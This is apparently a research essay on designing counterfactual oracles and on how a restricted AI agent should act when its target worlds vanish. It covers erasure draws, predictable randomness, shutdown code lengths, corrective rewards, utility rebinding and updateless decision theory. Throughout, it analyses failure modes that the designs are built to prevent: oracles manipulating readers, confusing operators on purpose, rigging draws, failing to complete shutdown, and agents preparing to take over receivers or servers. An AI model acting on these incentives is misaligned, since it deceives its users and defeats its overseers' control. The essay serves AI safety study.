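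The designers could instead have the oracle suppose that the draws erase all its answers, however often people ask. For n attempts this has a probability of p^n, which is one in a million if p is 0.01 and n is 3. Armstrong objected that the imagined world would then contain somebody very frustrated, and that this world would determine every answer the oracle gave. After three failures, a user might call an engineer or postpone the decision that needed the forecast, and either could affect the outcome. The supposition also changes the oracle's beliefs about the past. If the device has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being stuck, supposing one erasure raises that probability to about 1%, two to 50%, and three to 99%.

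A better remedy is to ask all the questions at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions in one episode. A single draw erases or releases all the answers, and the reward is the sum of their scores. With twenty questions, the probability that all the answers are erased is then p instead of p^20. The users still have to leave the whole batch alone after an erasure, so they shouldn't ask the oracle anything they can't do without.

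### Several oracles with separate draws

Even users who never ask twice may have access to somebody else's oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer, but expects people to read the other's. Suppose two such oracles forecast the company's profit, and either forecast has the full effect on readers by itself. Each oracle's answer must then satisfy

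o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

which gives 10.39, almost the same as the self-fulfilling 10.5. Neither oracle is trying to manipulate anyone.

If both oracles used the same draw, they would lose their answers together and each would say 6. A single company could arrange this for its own oracles. Competitors would have to agree to it, and human analysts and trading programs publish forecasts too. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would have to base its forecasts on a world where oracles do not and cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train one to do this. Such a world would also violate Armstrong's condition, because its history would have to be very different from ours. They note that the oracle's forecasts might still help with research on AI safety, but would be of little use for deciding how to delay advanced AI.

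They also suggest having the oracle imagine that a much simpler oracle with fixed answers has replaced it. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one and gives people less reason to look for another forecaster. Someone other than the oracle should choose the fixed answers.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasure into the oracle's planning model. The people in the model always see a blank screen, while the real users get every answer. The oracle therefore never observes what people do after seeing a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them no more about the current question than a blank screen would. Erasing some real answers at random could also show it how people respond to a blank screen. The design has the same weakness as the original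 if the people in the model respond to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle.

### Randomness with a traceable past

A draw works as a scrambling point only if the oracle can't predict it. If the draw comes from a software random number generator that takes its starting value from the clock, an oracle that knows the program and the time can calculate it. If the result is "release", then supposing an erasure means supposing that the clock was wrong or that somebody altered the program, and the oracle makes its forecast for a world where one of those things happened. If its model allows no such explanation, the erasure has probability zero and all the oracle's answers tie.

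Programmers do make this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign*, a 2026 security report, describes a cryptography library whose secret keys should have been unpredictable. When the library ran on Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript on servers, the state of an ordinary random number generator at the moment the library loaded determined every key.

The designers therefore have to consider what a more capable agent could work out, as well as what they can. A quantum measurement is the safest choice, because on the standard account no earlier fact determines its result. But the detector and wiring are ordinary equipment, and an agent may be able to predict their faults.

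### An accurate forecast for the wrong world

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises an objection that applies even when the draw is perfect. The oracle's answer assumes that nobody will read it, and that assumption is false once somebody does. If the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer then describes a world other than the real one. In the company example, the oracle predicts 6 and the company makes 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this error in exchange for an oracle that doesn't try to influence its readers.

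Heitzig wants answers that remain correct after people read them. Often several answers would, and an oracle that chose one would also be choosing what happens. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% or 90% would each prove correct if the oracle gave it as the answer. Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of values. A fixed rule selects the smallest set that exactly matches the outcomes readers could bring about by acting on any part of the set, or on no answer at all.

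For simple questions, if people react steadily enough, the answer is a range from the forecast of what would happen if the oracle gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly announcing a forecast and correcting it. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. A reader who believes 6 helps to produce 7.8, and one who believes 10.5 helps to produce 10.5, so both outcomes are in the range. But a range can be too wide to be useful. If the rule must include all the startup's self-fulfilling values, the founder learns only that her chance of success is between 10% and 90%. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to answers nobody has given, and Heitzig leaves open how it should learn this.

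*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to leave the past unchanged without a physical draw. The predictor treats its published answer as set from outside. This removes the causal arrows leading into the answer, so supposing a particular answer gives no evidence about what came before it. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published answers never influence the current round of training. If publishing any one of several answers would make that answer true, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

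This design erases no answers, and it forecasts the world in which people read them. However, it requires the predictor to have learned correctly what its answers cause. A physical draw is actually independent of the past, and it also produces examples of what happens when nobody reads the answer.

### How long the code can be

An agent on the noisy wire has to explain a signal that it has already seen, so the length of the code matters too. Noise spells a particular code of L bits with probability 2^−L. Let q be the chance that the instrument shows ON when the noise spelled something else. Coincidence is the likelier explanation if

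2^−L > q, which means L < log2(1/q)

If q is one in a million, the limit is 19.93 bits, so the code can have at most 19. Noise produces a given 19-bit code 1.9 times in a million and a given 20-bit code 0.95 times in a million.

But making coincidence the likelier explanation may not be enough, because the agent also weighs its payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, it tries to take over from a running receiver whenever the false reading's share of the probability is above 4/15. With 19 bits that share is 34%, so the agent still tries to take over. With 18 bits it is 21%, and the agent dismantles its preparations. If t is the largest share at which the agent still does what its designers want, the rule becomes

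L < log2(1/q) + log2(t / (1 − t))

which here is 19.93 − 1.46, or 18.47.

Better instruments allow longer codes. Each check of the kind described earlier adds 3.3 bits to the maximum length, but the one-in-a-trillion memory fault, which passes every check, still limits the code to 39 bits.

Short codes are easier to match by accident or by guessing. A random signal has one chance in 524,288 of matching a 19-bit code, compared with about one in 10^30 for a 100-bit code. A wrong guess makes the receiver erase itself, but an attacker who could reach many receivers could keep trying.

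With a shorter code, the agent also gives more weight to the unlikely case that the receiver switched on. With 100 bits, only a loss of about 10^31 in that case could deter it from preparing to take over, but with 19 bits a loss of about 4.7 million is enough. When the stakes are high, the agent would therefore start to take precautions against that case, even if its designers wanted it to ignore the case altogether.

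### What to check about the event

Before relying on an event, a designer should be able to confirm each of the following:

1. The event is equally probable whatever happened before it. One test is to ask the agent about known earlier facts, with and without supposing the event, and compare its answers.
2. The intended cause of the event is much more probable than all its other possible causes together, including stuck devices and forged records.
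3. The draw comes after the agent has committed itself to an answer, and a far more capable agent couldn't predict the result.
4. The agent can't change the event's probability, and doesn't believe that it can.
5. A single draw covers all related questions and every oracle that people might consult instead, and the users have agreed in advance not to ask again.
6. An automatic system can score the answer without anyone reading it, and the agent can't interfere with the score.
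7. The world that follows the event is similar enough to the real one for its forecasts to be useful.
8. If the agent will see a coded signal, the code is short enough for coincidence to beat a false reading by the margin that the payoffs require, and long enough to resist guessing.
9. Somebody has decided what happens to the agent when it learns that the event did not occur.

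## Deciding what the agent should do when no target world is left

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is supposed to shut down before anyone reads its answer. Suppose a fault leaves one running, and a video feed then shows it an operator reading its grain forecast. The oracle earns credit for accuracy only if the random draw erased the forecast, which happens 1% of the time. It also thinks that after one erasure in a thousand, someone would forge a video of a reader. The forged video is now its only target world, with a remaining probability of 0.00001/0.99001, or one in 99,001. (All the numbers about this oracle are invented.)

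| What the oracle does next | Its utility if the video is forged | Its utility if someone is reading | Value to the operators if someone is reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a forger | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Helps the operator understand the forecast | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a stricter version of the case, the oracle ruled out forgery from the start, so the video leaves the oracle with no target world. Its designers could let it keep acting on whatever probability remains, make it stop, give it a second goal, reinterpret its goal, or have it follow a policy chosen in advance.

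### Keep acting on whatever probability remains

The simplest response is to change nothing. The oracle then searches for a forger, because searching has an expected utility of about 0.00005 and the other two actions have zero.

The best argument for this is that only the oracle's target worlds can make one action better than another for it, so any other choice would be worse by its own standard. Some philosophers reason the same way about ethics. Non-naturalist normative realism is the view that there are facts about what people should do, and that these facts don't depend on anyone's mind or reduce to facts about the natural world. Some find this view improbable but think nothing matters unless it is true, so they act as if it were.

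The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises this reasoning in *Against the normative realist's wager*. In his main example, an angel offers a deal to someone who gives realism a probability of 1%. If realism is true, the person gets $100. If it is false, the angel burns the person, their family and a hundred innocent children alive. Someone who is sure that nothing matters if realism is false should value this deal at $1 and accept it. Their calculation leaves out the other 99%, just as the oracle's leaves out the worlds with a reader.

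Carlsmith would refuse the deal for two reasons. First, he thinks people who make the wager are too confident that nothing could matter in a purely natural world. Suppose someone gives 10% to realism, 1% to things mattering without it, and 89% to nothing mattering. By the wager's logic, saving one life if realism is true is worth the same as saving ten if it is false. Carlsmith suggests that people ask what number they would really accept in place of ten, and puts his own well below one. Second, he thinks that if there were no facts about what matters, nothing would require anyone to be indifferent. A person who believed there were no such facts could still want the children to live.

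This second reason doesn't apply to the oracle, which has no leftover concern for its readers because its utility function gives every action the same value when someone is reading. But its designers care about the operators, so Carlsmith's reply gives them a reason not to build an agent that acts this way, even if the agent itself has no reason to act differently.

Carlsmith's first reason suggests a repair. The designers could make the oracle uncertain about its own goal, so that it assigns some probability to the operators' interests counting even when someone is reading. With the figures in the table, any probability above one in 99,000 would make it help the operator instead of searching. But the same uncertainty would affect the oracle while it was writing its forecast. If the probability were 1%, the oracle would give a weight of 0.0099 to the forecast's effects on readers and 0.01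 to its accuracy after an erasure. It would then care almost as much about influencing readers as about accuracy, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

Carlsmith concedes that people who would otherwise fall into complete indifference and despair do better to make the wager. An oracle's operators might prefer indifference, since an oracle that cares about nothing has no reason to take over their server to look for a forger. In the stricter version of the case, the oracle becomes indifferent whatever the operators prefer.

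### Stop, and decide how to break ties

The counterfactual oracle's usual shutdown is a response of this kind, and it disrupts the operators' work very little. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the operators can immediately start another oracle on the next question unless there was an erasure. Resetting the oracle's memory would work similarly, since an oracle with no record of the reader would again assign a 1% chance to its next answer being erased.

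This response is weak because it depends on the shutdown working. If the shutdown fails, as it did here, the oracle has no reason to complete it. As long as the oracle thinks the video might be forged, it prefers searching to shutting down. If it has no target world left, it values shutting down the same as every other action.

An agent still does something when all its actions tie. A program that compares actions and keeps the best one so far will take the first action on its list, or the last, depending on whether the programmer wrote "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". If the expected utilities contain tiny rounding errors, those errors will determine the choice. Choosing at random can be dangerous. If 3 of the 1,000 messages an oracle could send would do serious harm, an oracle that sent a random message every minute would have a 95% chance of sending at least one of them within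 1,000 minutes.

The designers should therefore choose the tie-break themselves. They could add a rule that the oracle shuts down whenever all its actions tie, but this rule would do nothing if the remaining probability were one in a trillion, because the actions would not quite tie. A small reward for shutting down when someone is reading would work for both exact ties and near ties. Here, any reward above about 0.00005 makes shutting down better than searching. The reward must also be small enough not to distract the oracle from accuracy. The oracle must still be unable to influence the draw, or it might try to get its answer released to collect the reward.

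Shutting down suits an oracle because its operators lose only a forecast. If a system controls machinery, an abrupt stop could be the most dangerous of the tied actions, so its designers might make it hand control to a person before it shuts down.

### Switch to a second goal

The designers could instead give the oracle a new goal, such as helping the operator, as soon as someone reads its answer. The oracle would then remain useful and have a reason to prefer one action to another even when its first goal gives it none.

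But an oracle that knows about the switch will prepare for it. Suppose it can write either a clear forecast or a confusing one. If the draw erases the forecast, the oracle gets a reward of 10 for a clear one and 9 for a confusing one. If someone reads the forecast, the oracle can get 2 by helping after a clear one and 6 after a confusing one, because a confused operator needs more help. With a plain switch, the expected reward is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08 for the clear forecast and 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.03 for the confusing one, so the oracle writes the confusing one.

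If the oracle could also influence the draw, it would have the same incentives as the AI with the shutdown button. It would try to prevent the switch after a clear forecast, when an erasure is worth 10 and a reader is worth 2, and would try to hasten it if helping were worth 12.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a corrective reward, which the agent receives once, just after the switch:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

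R is the first goal, R′ is the second, and h is everything the agent has observed and done so far. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could still have expected from the first goal, and V(R′, π, h) is what it expects from the second under its own policy π. In effect, the agent gives up everything it expects to gain from the second goal and receives what it could still have expected from the first.

The oracle's first goal pays nothing once someone is reading, so the corrective reward simply takes away the expected gain from helping.

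| Forecast | If erased | From helping, if read | Corrective reward, if read | Value with a plain switch | Value with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 2 | −2 | 2.08 | 0.10 |
| Confusing | 9 | 6 | −6 | 6.03 | 0.09 |

The oracle now writes the clear forecast. Once it has received the correction, it can't change that amount, so it still gains by helping the operator as well as it can. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, an agent corrected this way does what is best for the first goal until the switch and what is best for the second goal afterwards.

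The correction also works on the robot that gave everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. The robot now compares only the penalties it risks at the entrance. Its chance of a penalty is 1 in 200 if it gives everyone a wristband and 1 in 300 if it goes by appearance, so it goes by appearance. Later, it serves anyone who has a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the correction is unstable, because an agent could delete it without changing its expected reward. They suggest leaving the agent a small fraction ε of what it expects from the second goal, so that the correction becomes V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) × V(R′, π, h). They think such an agent would probably still behave as intended, but ε has to be very small if the first goal depends on a rare event. With ε at 1%, the clear forecast is worth 0.120 to the oracle and the confusing one 0.149, so the oracle goes back to confusing its readers.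 In this example ε has to be below about 0.25%, because a reader is 99 times as likely as an erasure.

The correction removes only the incentives that the second goal adds. The oracle's first goal alone still makes it prefer having its forecast erased to having it read, so it must be unable to rig the draw. For events that an agent can influence, Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest making the agent's goal depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, the robot could earn its reward for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always asked for identification, so it would gain nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But this method would not let operators control an agent by pressing a button, because the agent's goal would depend on whether they would have pressed it under the default policy.

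The hardest part is choosing the second goal. The designers restricted the oracle's objective because they didn't trust it with a goal that involved its readers, and helping the operator is such a goal. They could limit the oracle to a short list of replies they had already judged safe, as in the low-bandwidth oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe alongside the counterfactual one. Even then, several replies might be dangerous in combination, since two messages of up to five bits might be unsafe together even if each is safe alone.

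### Reinterpret the goal

Sometimes an agent runs out of target worlds because its designers defined its goal using a mistaken picture of the world. The standard example is the diamond maximiser, whose designers knew only classical atoms. A sensible person in its position would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and that the bonds between atoms were shared electrons. If the machine did the same, it could go on making diamonds. Reinterpreting the goal this way is called utility rebinding, and the best argument for it is that it preserves the goal's purpose.

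Arbital was slightly too pessimistic in stating that nobody had a formula for this, because de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already proposed one for simple models. In these models, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent has a fixed set of actions and sensor readings. De Blanc's method finds a translation, φ, that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into:

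new utility of state s = sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × old utility of o

To find φ, the method also uses a translation in the other direction, written here as ψ. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

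[sum over actions x of D(T1(x) ‖ ψ T0(x) φ) + D(T0(x) ‖ φ T1(x) ψ)] + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + D(A0 ‖ A1 ψ)

T0(x) and T1(x) are tables of how action x changes the state in the old and new models, and A0 and A1 are tables of what the sensors show in each state. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra translation in each sensor term, but the tables would not then fit together. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

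De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the two inner squares of the old corridor. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as one would hope. If the old squares had instead been worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones would be worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4.

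The result is sensible, but the example is very easy. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle square of the longer corridor comes back as itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open how to handle continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. The method assumes that the agent has already adopted the new model, which a diamond maximiser that can consider only classical atoms never does.

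Paul Christiano objected on the Arbital page that the problem comes from hard-coding the goal. Six months later, he still considered this a serious concern and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. Christiano said that everyone he had asked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the problem, fell back on a subtler, unpublished justification. He did accept that getting agents to care about things in the world, rather than their own perceptions, was a real problem.

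Christiano's objection is strong against hand-written goals, but learning what "carbon" means would not settle every case. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts depends on why somebody wanted diamonds. Similarly, learning how chimpanzees' brains work doesn't settle how much people should care about chimpanzees. Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers about unclear cases, but notes that the agent might also have to reinterpret "programmer".

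Later research has moved from searching for a formula towards using learned models, as Christiano recommended. One version of the problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, starts with an AI that has learned to predict what a camera will show. The designers then train a second component to report whether a diamond is really in its vault, even when people couldn't tell from the video.

A fully automatic solution would have to be surprisingly powerful. Suppose the reporting component never falsely reported a diamond and could always settle at least one case beyond its training examples. Its designers could then repeatedly add its answers to the examples and retrain it. Eventually it would have to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count, although nobody had told it what the diamonds were for. It could avoid this by answering "unclear" in such cases, and a planner could still use it by aiming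 only for outcomes in which the diamond was clearly present.

Rebinding can repair a restriction that the designers made by accident, but it would be a mistake for the oracle because it would undo a restriction they made on purpose. Suppose the oracle's model left out readers, so that every forecast in it was unread. A rebinding method would probably translate "an accurate forecast that someone read" into "an accurate forecast". The oracle would then earn credit for accuracy even when someone had read its forecast, and having already given the forecast, it would have a reason to make it come true. It might spend the hour persuading the operator to buy or sell grain until the price matched.

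### Follow a policy chosen in advance

The last response is for the oracle to choose a complete policy before it observes anything, and then follow it whatever it sees. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed such a theory, which became known as updateless decision theory. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally states a later version. The agent calculates the expected utility of every possible policy f, where f assigns an action f(x) to each observation x. It adopts the policy with the highest expected utility, and from then on it only has to look up the action for what it observes.

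Such an agent never conditions on its evidence, so one might expect it to behave differently from the agents considered so far. It does not, if there are no copies of it and nobody predicts its choices. What the agent would have done after some other observation then makes no difference to what happens. If its policy also doesn't affect what it observes, the expected utility of a policy is

EU(f) = sum over observations x of [sum over worlds w where the agent observes x of P(w) × u(f(x), w)]

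Each bracket contains only one of the policy's choices, f(x), so the agent can choose the best action for each observation separately. Dividing a bracket by P(x), the prior probability of observing x, gives the expected utility of f(x) conditional on x. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the updateless agent picks the same action as an agent that conditions on x. If the agent makes several choices in a row, the same argument applies to each choice, starting with the last and working backwards.

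When the oracle plans for the case where it sees a reader, for example, searching adds 0.00001 × 5 to its policy's expected utility and helping adds nothing, so it plans to search, as before. *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates this agreement between planning and conditioning with an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy for predicting each draw gives red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, as conditioning also recommends.

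If observation x leaves no target world, the bracket equals P(x) × c for every action, where c is the agent's constant utility in all other worlds, so every action ties. If x had a prior probability of zero, the bracket is zero for every action. Conditioning on x would then require dividing by zero, but the updateless agent still has a well-defined value for every policy. This and the fact that the agent never regrets its plan are the best arguments for the updateless approach. Its main failure is that it still doesn't determine which action to take, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

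The derivation fails if somebody predicts the agent's choices. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, an agent with $100 faces a fair coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks it for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays it $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100, so the updateless agent pays. An agent that conditions on heads expects to gain nothing by paying, so it keeps its money.

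Designers could use this to fill the gap. They could test a copy of the oracle by showing it a reader, and reward the oracle for accuracy after an erasure only if the copy shuts down. What the oracle would do in front of a reader would then affect its utility in target worlds. If an accurate forecast gives a utility of 10, a policy of shutting down has an expected utility of 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and any other policy has none. The updateless oracle would therefore shut down on seeing a real reader, even with no target world left. An oracle that conditioned on seeing the reader might do the same if it thought it could be the copy, but otherwise would have no reason to.

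A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a more ambitious approach, in which the agent works out what action its creator would have listed for each possible observation in a giant table, given unlimited time and computing power, and takes that action. An objection in another comment is that people can't state everything they want, so nobody could give the agent a complete description of its creator's preferences. But the designers can fill in the entry for a single observation, such as "someone is reading the answer", themselves.

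### Matching the response to the reason for the restriction

The responses lead to very different behaviour in the two versions of the case.

| Response | If the video might be forged | If no target world is left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep acting | Searches for a forger | All actions tie |
| Stop, with a small reward for shutting down | Shuts down | Shuts down |
| Switch to a second goal | Helps the operator | Helps the operator |
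| Reinterpret the goal | Tries to make its forecast come true | Tries to make its forecast come true |
| Follow a policy chosen in advance, without a test | Searches for a forger | All actions tie |

Shutting down is the best of these options for an oracle whose designers restricted its objective on purpose. The designers don't have to find a second goal that would be safe around readers, and a small reward for shutting down works whether or not any target world is left. They can also avoid the situation by using the oracle from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, whose erasures are only imagined, so seeing a real reader doesn't rule out any of the worlds it plans for.

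If the designers restricted the objective by accident, as with the diamond maximiser, shutting down wastes a machine whose purpose still makes sense. Only reinterpreting the goal would preserve that purpose. If the machine has no reliable way to do that, it could stop and ask its designers what they now mean by carbon, as long as it can still identify them.

Conditional values are different because the person who holds them may be wrong about what they value. Someone who thinks that moral effort matters only if people have free will could try a version of Carlsmith's test by asking how many lives they would have to save in a world without free will to justify giving up the chance to save one in a world with it. If they can name any number, they do care about what happens without free will, and evidence against free will would still leave them with something to act for.
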